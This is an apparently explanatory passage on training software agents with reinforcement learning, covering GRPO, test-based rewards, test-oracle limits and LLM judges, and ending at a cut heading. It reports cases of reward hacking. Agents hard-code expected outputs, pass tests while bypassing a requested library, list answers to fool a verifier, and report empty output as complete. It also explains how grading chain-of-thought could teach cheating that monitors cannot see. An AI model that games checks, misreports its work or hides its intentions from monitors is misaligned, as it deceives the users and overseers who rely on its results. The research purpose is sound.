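# Training Software Agents on Goals That Automatic Tests Cannot Check

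## How a reward trains a software agent

A software agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands and edit code, and that keeps working until it submits a finished piece of work. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage of training, the reward is almost the only way developers can shape the weights to reflect what they want.

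For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for example by checking whether a bug fix makes a failing test pass. Many other things people want from software have no such program to check them, and how to train agents on those goals is much less settled.

A charity might ask an agent to build a web application in which volunteers record their expenses. The totals must be right. The application must be easy to use, even for volunteers who open it once a month to enter a bus fare. The next developer must also be able to extend it, for example if the charity starts to pay people in a second currency. A program can check the totals fairly well by entering known expenses and comparing the sums, but no available program can measure how easy the application is to use or extend. An open-ended software goal is a request like this one, whose success depends at least partly on qualities that no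 available program can check.

### One attempt

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action or answer in a given situation. The situation is all the text so far, including the request, the commands already run and their output. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results and the final product.

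*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes the basic loop. The task comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from GitHub repositories. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. It issues shell commands one at a time, receiving the output of each before issuing the next, until it submits. Then the repository's tests run, and their result determines the reward.

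Attempts can be long. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow the agent up to 200 turns per software task in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report on a 30-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the median attempt at about 12 minutes, with roughly 2% of attempts taking more than an hour. The usual reward for a whole attempt is one bit, which Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* as 1 if the final code change passes the checking program and 0 otherwise.

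### From eight scores to one update

Suppose the policy attempts the expense application eight times and, for now, that the reward comes from a test suite that checks the totals. The attempts differ because the policy picks its words partly by chance. One attempt passes. The training procedure then has to determine in which direction to change the weights and by how much.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this by comparing each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, with reward $r_i$, the *advantage* is

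$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

or, in words, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. An attempt above the mean gets a positive advantage and an attempt below it a negative one.

If one of eight attempts is accepted, the mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected attempt gets about −0.35. If six of the eight were accepted, the mean would be 0.75, the standard deviation would be about 0.463, and each accepted attempt would get only about 0.54.

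| Accepted attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

A rare success therefore affects training much more than a common one. Most of the difference comes from subtracting the mean, which alone would give the lone success 0.875 and each of the six successes 0.25, a ratio of 3.5. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the ratio to about 4.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among GRPO's biases, since tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed, or nearly all fail, have a small standard deviation and therefore larger advantages. The exact figures also depend on which standard deviation one uses, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Wu and colleagues calculate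 it by dividing by the full group size instead of one less, which would change 2.47 and 0.54 to 2.65 and 0.58.

The procedure then applies the advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the policy wrote during the attempt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in the same situations, and a negative one makes them less likely. A larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. The original version of GRPO also has a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage favours. The updated policy then makes a new batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

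This update does not identify why the accepted attempt passed. If the agent spent forty turns in the wrong folder before it fixed a rounding error, those forty turns get the same 2.47 as the fix. Over enough attempts, useless turns should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel. That takes many attempts, which is one reason to use large groups. Yang and colleagues run 64 attempts per software task.

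In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing zero by zero). Wu and colleagues stress that the policy learns nothing from such a group, even if one of the failed attempts was one line away from working. Builders of training sets therefore look for tasks that the current policy solves sometimes. Yang and colleagues ran 16 trial attempts at each software task, then removed the tasks on which all 16 passed and a random 90% of those on which none passed.

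Many versions of the training objective also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The procedure keeps a frozen copy of that model and compares the probabilities that the copy and the current policy assign to the same text. The penalty grows as the two diverge, so a change in behaviour has to increase the reward by more than it increases the penalty. This protects some of the starting model's many abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In experiments for *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of open models and training recipes, a weaker penalty let the model move further from its starting point, and its average score over a broad set of benchmarks usually fell. The penalty also limits useful learning, and practice varies. Yang and colleagues drop it in most of their training stages but keep a small one when they train on human preferences, to preserve the model's other abilities.

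### Where the reward comes from

The GRPO formula works on any number in the place of $r_i$, whatever produced it.

A reward computed by a program, such as a test suite or an answer checker, is called a *verifiable reward*, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term slightly overstates how reliable the reward is, because the program can make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the checker as a noisy channel with one error rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting right ones.

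The reward can also come from an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads or uses the agent's work and returns a score or a preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction becomes the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the standard training objective for such a model only requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

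People can score attempts, but not as fast as a large training run produces them. Reflection reports more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about forty per second. Human labels are therefore mostly used to train a model that scores the attempts.

A single training pipeline can mix these sources. Yang and colleagues use tests for competitive programming and for agents that work inside a repository. They use an LLM judge for questions about long documents and for code repairs, because most of the repair tasks came without an environment to run the code. For general conversation, they use a reward model trained on human preferences. For the charity's application, tests could cover the totals, a judge could open the entry form and rate it, a preference model could learn from volunteers' choices between two versions, and an experienced developer could read the code.

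A score can also apply to a whole attempt or to a single step. An *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished work, like all the rewards described so far. A *process label* marks whether one step of a trajectory was good. A *process reward model* learns from these labels to score new steps, taking the earlier steps into account. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, tested both kinds of reward. In its process version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones, so different parts of one attempt can have different advantages. The forty turns in the wrong folder no longer have to get the same credit as the fix. However, someone has to define what a step is and then label a great many of them.

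### Reward hacking

Each of these sources yields a measured reward that stands in for the quality the developers care about. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward while that quality stays the same or gets worse.

The definition compares two quantities and does not involve intent. Suppose one of the eight attempts at the expense application passes because it contains a table of the test suite's sample expenses with the expected totals typed in. If the other seven fail, this attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a genuine solution would have got, and the update makes similar code more likely next time. This can happen if the agent produces just one flawed attempt and the checker accepts it.

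Attempts that pass without a valid solution are a practical worry at the largest scale. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, an attempt can do this by changing the tests, hard-coding outputs or exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation software. During the report's training run, an LLM judge inspected the final code change in software and terminal attempts that had passed, and a flagged attempt received the same reward as a failed one of equal length. The team had to update the judge's criteria mid-run as new hacks appeared.

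*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the absence of a learned reward model as RLVR's main advantage, and names solutions that pass the check without being correct as its only failure mode. A fixed program has no learned errors to exploit, but this failure mode is still reward hacking, and the size of the problem depends on the checker. It may be small for a maths problem with a single numerical answer. A test suite checks only a few of an application's behaviours, which leaves much more room for incorrect solutions to pass.

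### How RLVR became the standard method

From about 2022, the reward for training language models usually came from a model of human preference, and the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* replaced that network with the mean reward of a group of answers sampled for the same question, which saved considerable memory and computation. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

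*Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. It kept PPO but replaced the reward model with a function that checked each response and gave 10 points if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The training used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction-following. The gains were modest (the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school maths problems), and the team left more complex checks, such as running code, to later work. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to both *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeekMath*. The credit to *DeepSeekMath* seems generous, because its GRPO experiments still took their scores from a trained reward model.

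*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, made the method standard. Its developers combined GRPO with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format in mathematics, coding and logic. They left neural reward models out of reasoning training because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large runs. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" and linked most of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models to it. Nature Asia's summary of the R1 paper reports scores of 77.9% and 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark for the two versions of the model, but notes that some software engineering tasks had yet to improve markedly.

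Unlike a maths problem, each task for a software agent needs a working copy of a repository, with its dependencies installed and tests that run. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces how the supply of these tasks grew. According to the paper, SWE-Gym turned real GitHub issues into training environments, SWE-smith reached tens of thousands of tasks by planting artificial bugs in real code, and SWE-Universe reached on the order of a million. Reflection started from several million verifiable tasks, in software and other fields, and kept nearly one million of the hardest and cleanest. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark outside the training data, its model solved 35% of tasks on a single try when the training run was 79% complete, and 41% at the end.

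## Why test-based reward does not cover open-ended software goals

Each of the nearly one million tasks in Reflection's training run came with a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The charity has only a request a few sentences long. Before a training run could reward an agent for meeting that request, somebody would have to turn it into written requirements, the requirements into tests, and the test results into a number, losing part of what the charity wants at each step.

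### From goal to requirements to tests to reward

Written requirements contain only the part of the charity's goal that somebody thought of and put into words. "The total equals the sum of the approved expenses" is a good requirement. "The form is easy to use" matches the goal, but two people could disagree about whether a given form meets it. So the writer usually replaces it with something definite, such as a limit of five fields. That limit is a guess about what makes a form easy to use, and a form with four badly labelled fields satisfies it.

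A test then runs the application in one situation and compares the result with the expected one. For example, it enters expenses of 4.20 and 11.50 and checks that the total is 15.70. The tester picks a few dozen such situations and hopes that the application behaves equally well in the rest. The tester may miss the case where a volunteer deletes an expense while the treasurer is approving it. The requirement about the next developer is even harder to test, because it concerns a change that nobody has made yet, and a test can only run code that exists.

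| What the charity wants | A written requirement | A test for it | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers get back what they spent | The total equals the sum of the approved expenses | Enter known expenses and compare the total | Situations that nobody thought of entering |
| Volunteers manage without help | A volunteer can enter a bus fare within a minute | Count the fields on the form | Whether a volunteer understands the fields |
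| The next developer can extend the code | The calculations are separate from the pages | Call the calculation functions directly and compare the sums | Whether the pages use those functions, and whether a second currency would fit |

The last step turns the test results into a reward. If the reward is the usual single bit, an application that fails one test out of fifty gets the same reward as a blank page. Rewarding the share of tests passed would fix that, but two applications that pass every test would still get the same reward and the same advantage, even if a developer could extend one in an afternoon but would have to rewrite the other.

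Testing also changes the request. A program that tests the form has to find the "Save" button, so the instructions must specify the button's label or identifier in advance. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long software tasks, that fully hidden tests may force the instructions for such tasks to be too specific. Such instructions make some design decisions for the agent, including some that determine how easy the product is to use.

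### Where training tests come from

Developers of training tasks usually start from a merged code change, and rarely from a goal. A merged change is one that the project's maintainers have accepted into the main version of the code. It is a convenient starting point because it comes with a description of the problem, an accepted solution and, often, tests.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection's agents took a repository as it stood just before a change, studied the change and its tests, rebuilt the software environment and wrote a checking program. The program had to fail the old code, pass the new code and reject solutions that broke behaviour that already worked.

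The team then screened the tasks with language models. One agent looked for tests that were too narrow. Where practical, it wrote an alternative solution that fitted the description and checked whether the tests rejected it. Another agent looked for tests that were too weak. It listed the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then tried to write an incomplete solution that would pass those tests. The team discarded every task that failed the screening.

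This seems a sensible way to get a clean reward, but it also selects against open-ended goals. A task passes the screening only if a solver can work out every tested requirement from the description and the visible code. "Make the expense form friendlier" would be unlikely to pass, because many different forms would fit the description and no test could accept all of the good ones. Stricter screening therefore leaves tasks that are less like the charity's request.

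Reflection also generated tasks in which the agent had to build a substantial feature. To create each task, another agent removed a feature and its tests from a working repository, then described the missing behaviour as a new request. The hidden tests had to fail without the feature and pass once the original code was restored, so even these feature requests already had a working solution.

A new product has no merged change or earlier solution, so whoever writes its tests must first decide what the correct behaviour is. Software testers call the source of that decision a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the test-oracle problem. According to a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues, cited in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), most oracles in practice cover only some of the correct behaviour or describe it imprecisely.

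Arithmetic is the oracle for the expense totals, meaning the source of the correct answer. The charity's treasurer decides what should happen when a volunteer enters an expense dated next week, but may never have thought about it. The volunteers judge whether the software is easy to use, and a training run needs judgments far faster than they can give them.

People can write tests for whole products by hand, but the work is slow. Eleven contributors wrote the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, each of which would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Five of the tasks ask for clones of existing products, such as Slack and Excel, so test writers can settle many questions about correct behaviour by checking the original product. Even so, Desai and colleagues found that shell tests could not easily check the user experience. For four of the five clones, they added a language model that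 operates the application and grades its interface.

### What verifier's law implies

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed *verifier's law*, which says that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to solve it. He argues that a check is good for training if people agree on what a good solution is and the check is fast, can run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely, and gives graded scores. A test of the expense totals does well on most of these criteria. A trial with volunteers is slow and expensive, and the volunteers may disagree.

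Tasks that are easier to check tend to be easier to train on. "Law" is a strong word for this rule of thumb, since nobody has measured ease of training and ease of checking on scales that would show a fixed relation between them. But it fits well with the history of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which moved from mathematics to bug fixes in repositories that already had tests.

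The rule is less informative about tasks that are only partly checkable. The expense application has no single degree of checkability, because correct totals are easy to check and everything else is hard. The rule implies only that training will improve whatever the check measures. Wei's condition that a check should track quality closely partly covers this, but a check that tracks quality well among a policy's current attempts can track it badly after a thousand updates. For example, if most programmers who get the totals right also write tidy code, a test of the totals seems a fair test of tidiness until a policy is trained to optimise the totals alone.

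Skills can transfer, so training can improve abilities that it does not check. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that the model's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through the training run, although the run had included no search or browsing tasks up to that point. Test-based reward might similarly make an agent somewhat better at writing extensible code. But BrowseComp questions have definite answers, so the result is not evidence about qualities like ease of use.

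### When a check exists but almost nothing passes

A reliable check is also of little use if the policy almost never passes it. Suppose the charity did write tests for fifty separate requirements, and the policy met each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It would meet all fifty in only about 0.5% of attempts. A group of eight attempts would have a 96% chance of containing no successes, in which case the policy would learn nothing from the group under GRPO. Real requirements are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but long tasks with all-or-nothing rewards do run into this problem, which researchers call *sparse* reward.

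*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent hints to make the reward less sparse. The agent, built on Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, attempted 817 training tasks based on GitHub issues. When an attempt failed, a stronger model wrote a hint containing a plan, an explanation of the error and the files that probably needed changing, and the agent tried again. On average, 138 attempts (16.9%) succeeded without hints and 165 (20.3%) with them.

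Da and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, here one attempt that passed the tests and one that failed. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the model solved on a single try rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. The same training without hints reached 19.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on the hints. The 2.6-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty of about 3.6 points that the team reports for the final score. The training data also included attempts by the stronger model, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating it.

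These are 2025 results for a weak base model. Later agents do much better on tasks of this size, but low success rates are still a problem on longer ones. In *SWE-Marathon*, the average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and each of the 13 combinations of agent and model solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

The model that wrote the hints could see the reference patch, which is the code change that fixed the issue. This remedy for sparse reward therefore relied on the same merged change that supplied the tests, and a new product has neither the change nor the tests.

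### How good the existing tests are

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that people had checked by hand for reliability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them and found flawed tests in at least 82 (59.4%). It had picked problems that models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the 500. In a second audit in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.

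Both are evaluation sets, which developers use to measure finished models and try to keep out of the training data, so the audits do not measure the error rate in training tasks. The tests in a private training set might be better, if its builders screened them as strictly as Reflection did, or worse, since nobody can inspect a million tasks as closely as outside researchers have inspected these few hundred.

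The flawed tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions. In training, such a test gives a correct attempt the same reward as a failure. If a task description allows two reasonable solutions and the test accepts only one, training favours attempts that happen to match what the test's author had in mind. This kind of error occurs even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR checking programs, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers. Given reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the configuration.

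Tests also accept solutions they should reject. In a study cited by Ma and colleagues, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that 29.6% of SWE-bench patches that seemed to solve the issue behaved differently from the developers' fix. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so the comparison exposed at most 29.6% of these patches as bad. It also covered only how the code behaves when it runs, not how well it is written.

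In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, maintainers of repositories in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by AI agents that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after a review, so the result is better evidence of what the tests do not check than of how useful current agents are.

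*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests (proposed changes that await a maintainer's approval). Respondents did not reject a change just because an AI system had written it. But they wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, somebody who would answer questions and maintain the code later, and validation beyond continuous integration, the automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Rahman and colleagues point out that a correct change can still be hard to review. The survey covers only what respondents said they wanted, and busy reviewers may apply lower standards in practice.

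Merge rates in ordinary projects are a less useful measure. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found that maintainers had merged 65.0% of 8,106 bug-fix pull requests by five coding agents. They then read 326 of those closed without merging. The most common reason was that another pull request had already fixed the problem (22.1%), followed by failing tests (18.1%) and incorrect or incomplete fixes (15.3%). Many of the refusals therefore had nothing to do with the quality of the code. The sample also mixes changes that passed their tests with changes that failed, so it cannot replace METR's comparison.

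### A perfect score without the requested library

The expense application's tests might call the calculation functions directly and pass, while the pages use other code. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft observed the reverse, where the pages worked but the reusable code the customer asked for was unused or missing.

Two coding agents had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI as a library of reusable components. The original uses the web framework React, and the new library had to use a different framework, Angular. The agents were two configurations of GitHub Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Both could read the original's full source code, which left little doubt about the intended behaviour. The instructions explicitly called for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

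The score came from 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header to check whether the rows changed order. A component must be on a page to react to clicks, so the tests ran on a demonstration application that used the library. The original table passed all 222 tests.

There were three conditions, with three runs per agent in each, or 18 runs in all:

- In the first, the agent had no access to the tests, and the researchers scored its work afterwards.
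- In the second, the agent could run the tests as often as it liked, but the instructions told it to treat them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- In the third, it could run the tests and the instructions no longer contained that warning or some of the other guidance.

The agents never saw the test code, only the names of the tests and whether each had passed.

The researchers also audited the source code for four parts of the table that have to keep track of something: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They checked whether the demonstration application used the library's code for each part. In some cases the library had working code for a part, but the demonstration application had its own copy and never called the library's. In others the library had no such code.

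| Agent and condition | Tests passed out of 222 in each run | Audited parts (out of 4) with unused or missing library code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
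| GPT-5.5, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Both agents delivered real but incomplete libraries when they had no access to the tests. When they had access, every score but one was perfect or one short of perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs at least one of the four parts bypassed the library or was missing from it. One of the runs that scored 221 delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The one lower score, GPT-5.5's 161, came from a run in which the agent never ran the tests. It built a real library, about as complete as those built without access to the tests.

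To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled library code and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the audit had found to be in use made 12 of the 29 fail. They repeated the check on all twelve parts with unused library code, and the scores never depended on that code.

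The products whose library did work also lacked some parts. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included a manifest for publishing the library and 10 or 11 test files the agent wrote itself. None of the six Claude runs with access included either.

If these scores had been used as an all-or-nothing reward, only two of the nine GPT-5.5 runs would have got 1, and in both of them three of the four audited parts bypassed the library. All four of GPT-5.5's genuine libraries would have got 0. A reward based on the share of tests passed would have produced the same ranking. This is only an illustration, because runs with different instructions would not belong in one GRPO group. But the update would push the model towards the products that the customer did not ask for.

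Ma and colleagues call this behaviour "building to the test" rather than reward hacking, because a correct library would pass all the tests and the agents did not tamper with anything. The distinction is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it would not change a training update.

The researchers could easily have closed the gap that let agents ignore the library. The audit was mechanical, so a program could have checked whether the demonstration application called the library, and the researchers could have made this check part of the score. But the experiment shows that tests can omit an explicit written requirement even when the researchers are careful and a check is possible. Adding the missing check would have covered the library requirement, but perhaps not the publishing manifest or the agent's own tests, unless someone had thought to check those too.

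The study covers only two agents and one task, with three runs for each combination of agent and condition. The third condition changed several instructions at once, and the researchers themselves had to write the demonstration pages for the runs without tests. Most importantly, they observed finished products in use and did not train a model, and they leave open whether earlier training on test rewards caused the behaviour.

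### Good results on the examples and poor ones elsewhere

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, suggests that the problem extends beyond interface libraries. Coding agents had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of the 25 tasks, they started from an empty folder and a written requirement, so these tasks are more like the charity's request than a bug fix is. The coding agent could test its work on two example cases and received scores and feedback on them. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases, some of which tested requirements that were in the instructions but not in the examples.

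Eleven of the 50 runs on these tasks finished development scoring at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the products of those runs averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of these products had the two examples hard-coded. The best coding agent averaged 19.1 over the ten tasks.

Some of this drop comes from the design, since the new cases deliberately covered what the examples left out, and two examples are very few. But using more than two examples did not clearly help. On two tasks, going from no examples to two raised the average score by about 30 points, but going from two to four added nothing on one task and lowered the score on the other. This result is tentative because there were only three runs per condition and scores differed widely between runs.

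The benchmark also supports the use of tests. Wang and colleagues examined 270 runs of the finished products on new cases and found that 58.1% failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the product crashed or ran out of time. A language model that only read the source code could not tell which products would fail. With the weakest coding agent excluded, its average code-quality score was 44.2 for products that scored zero and 45.8 for the others.

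Software can pass such checks without producing most of the required output. One coding agent extended OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation. Its version passed every validity check on every new case, but each time it left four of the five required categories of output empty and reported that the job was complete.

A language model scored the agents' work on these tasks against written criteria. For the ten from-scratch tasks, that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also drafted the task materials and was one of the agents being tested. The low averages should therefore not count as precise measurements, but the crashes and empty output do not depend on the scoring.

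### What happens when a model trains on the gap

*Building to the Test* and *AgentSWE* describe finished agents. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) isolates the same weakness in a small training experiment on a logic task.

In the task, a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a general rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checking program applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on. This is equivalent to hard-coding the test suite's expected totals in the expense application.

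Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the trains and cars and checking the answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 answers that passed the first check and failed the second, and the full GPT-5 gave 4. Models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gave none.

This comparison is weaker evidence against RLVR than it looks. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, two of the open models definitely trained with RLVR, also gave no such answers, but Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter version with longer RLVR training, gave 13.

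The training experiment is more informative because only the reward differed. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the renaming check. In the run rewarded by the usual check, scores on both checks rose together until around step 250. After that, the usual-check score kept rising while the renaming-check score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per reward, a small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that training on an incomplete check can be enough to teach a model to list the answers.

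The better check worked because the researchers could write a program to test whether a rule was general, by changing the names and seeing whether the rule still held. The charity could check its totals in a similar way by generating new expenses for every attempt, so that a table of typed-in answers would fail. Nobody knows a comparable change that would distinguish a form that volunteers understand from one that merely has few fields.

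## How an LLM judge grades an agent's software

A person can often see that a form is confusing without being able to write a rule that separates confusing forms from clear ones. Language models can do this to some degree too, probably because their training text includes a lot of software and many complaints about it. An LLM judge can therefore give the expense form a numerical score for how user-friendly it is, and the GRPO formula can use that score like any other.

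Many judges are general-purpose language models given a prompt that contains some record of the agent's work, instructions for grading it and a format for the answer. A short program then extracts the grade from the answer. The designer's choices about the prompt determine which faults the judge can detect.

### What the judge sees

The judge sees at least the charity's request and the code. It can tell from these whether the form has a field for the date and whether the calculations are separate from the pages. It will have more trouble noticing that the "Save" button falls below the edge of a phone screen. When an agent changes existing software, the judge usually gets the code as a diff, which lists the added and removed lines with a little surrounding text. A diff is short, but it leaves out files the agent didn't change, and a new line may be wrong only because of something in one of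 those files.

Showing the judge more of the repository does not reliably solve this. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 pull requests and compared their comments with the problems that human reviewers had raised. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of those problems. All eight did worse when Kumar added context from the surrounding code, and worse again when he added information about the tests. Kumar attributes the drop to diluted attention, although even the longest prompts had a budget of about 2,500 tokens. The percentages are low partly because the models were scored against human comments, and two human reviewers of the same change would probably also raise different points.

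A judge can also operate the finished software, as a language model did to grade the interfaces of the product clones in *SWE-Marathon*. This seems the most relevant evidence for ease of use, because volunteers will use the running form and never see the code. But this kind of grading is slow, because the judge becomes an agent itself and needs a sandbox and many turns for each attempt. And a model that finds the "Save" button by reading the page's source has not had to find it on the screen, as a volunteer would.

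Finally, the judge can read the trajectory, which shows things the final code may not, such as whether the agent ever ran the application or copied the expected totals out of a test file. The main practical obstacle is length. In *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), a judge limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of the trajectories in full, while a limit of 128,000 tokens covered 99.5%.

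### What designers hide from the judge

A trajectory also contains the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong, as the OpenWiki agent's report of a complete job was. A judge that reads such an account before inspecting the product may believe it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, cite earlier evidence that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence a judge's decision. They therefore showed their judges only the problem, the final code change and any grading material, such as a rubric. Shum and colleagues gave their judge the entire trajectory, but they also trained it on the test results of many trajectories, so it had a chance to learn that confident agents often fail.

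A separate reason to hide the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting, from the judge is that developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the text may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

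This advantage could disappear if the chain of thought affects the reward. Suppose an agent writes "I'll just type in the expected totals" and then does so, and the judge reads the sentence and gives a low score. The update makes both the cheating and the sentence less likely. If the agent cheats in another attempt without mentioning it and the judge misses the cheating, that attempt keeps its high reward. Over many updates, the policy could learn to cheat without writing the sentence.

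OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. They recommend that automated graders, OpenAI's term for judges, should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen this reasoning, or chain of thought, in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

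Removing the chain of thought also hides evidence from the judge, since the sentence about typing in the totals would have exposed the cheating. One compromise is to show the judge the tool calls and their results but not the reasoning between them. A separate monitor can read the reasoning, as long as its findings do not affect the reward.

Withholding information from a judge does not by itself make it good at checking. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) tested a judge in which one small language model played three roles. The first role formed an opinion of a solution, the second split that opinion into separate claims, and the third checked the claims without seeing the reasoning behind them. Given a correct and a subtly wrong solution to the same problem, this judge picked the correct one in 20.7% of comparisons. The same model was right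 in 73.4% when asked directly for a verdict. Most of the judge's failures were ties. In about half of the comparisons, it had asked identical questions about both solutions, and the checker tended to agree with whatever claim it received. In the other half, accuracy was still only 36.9%.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

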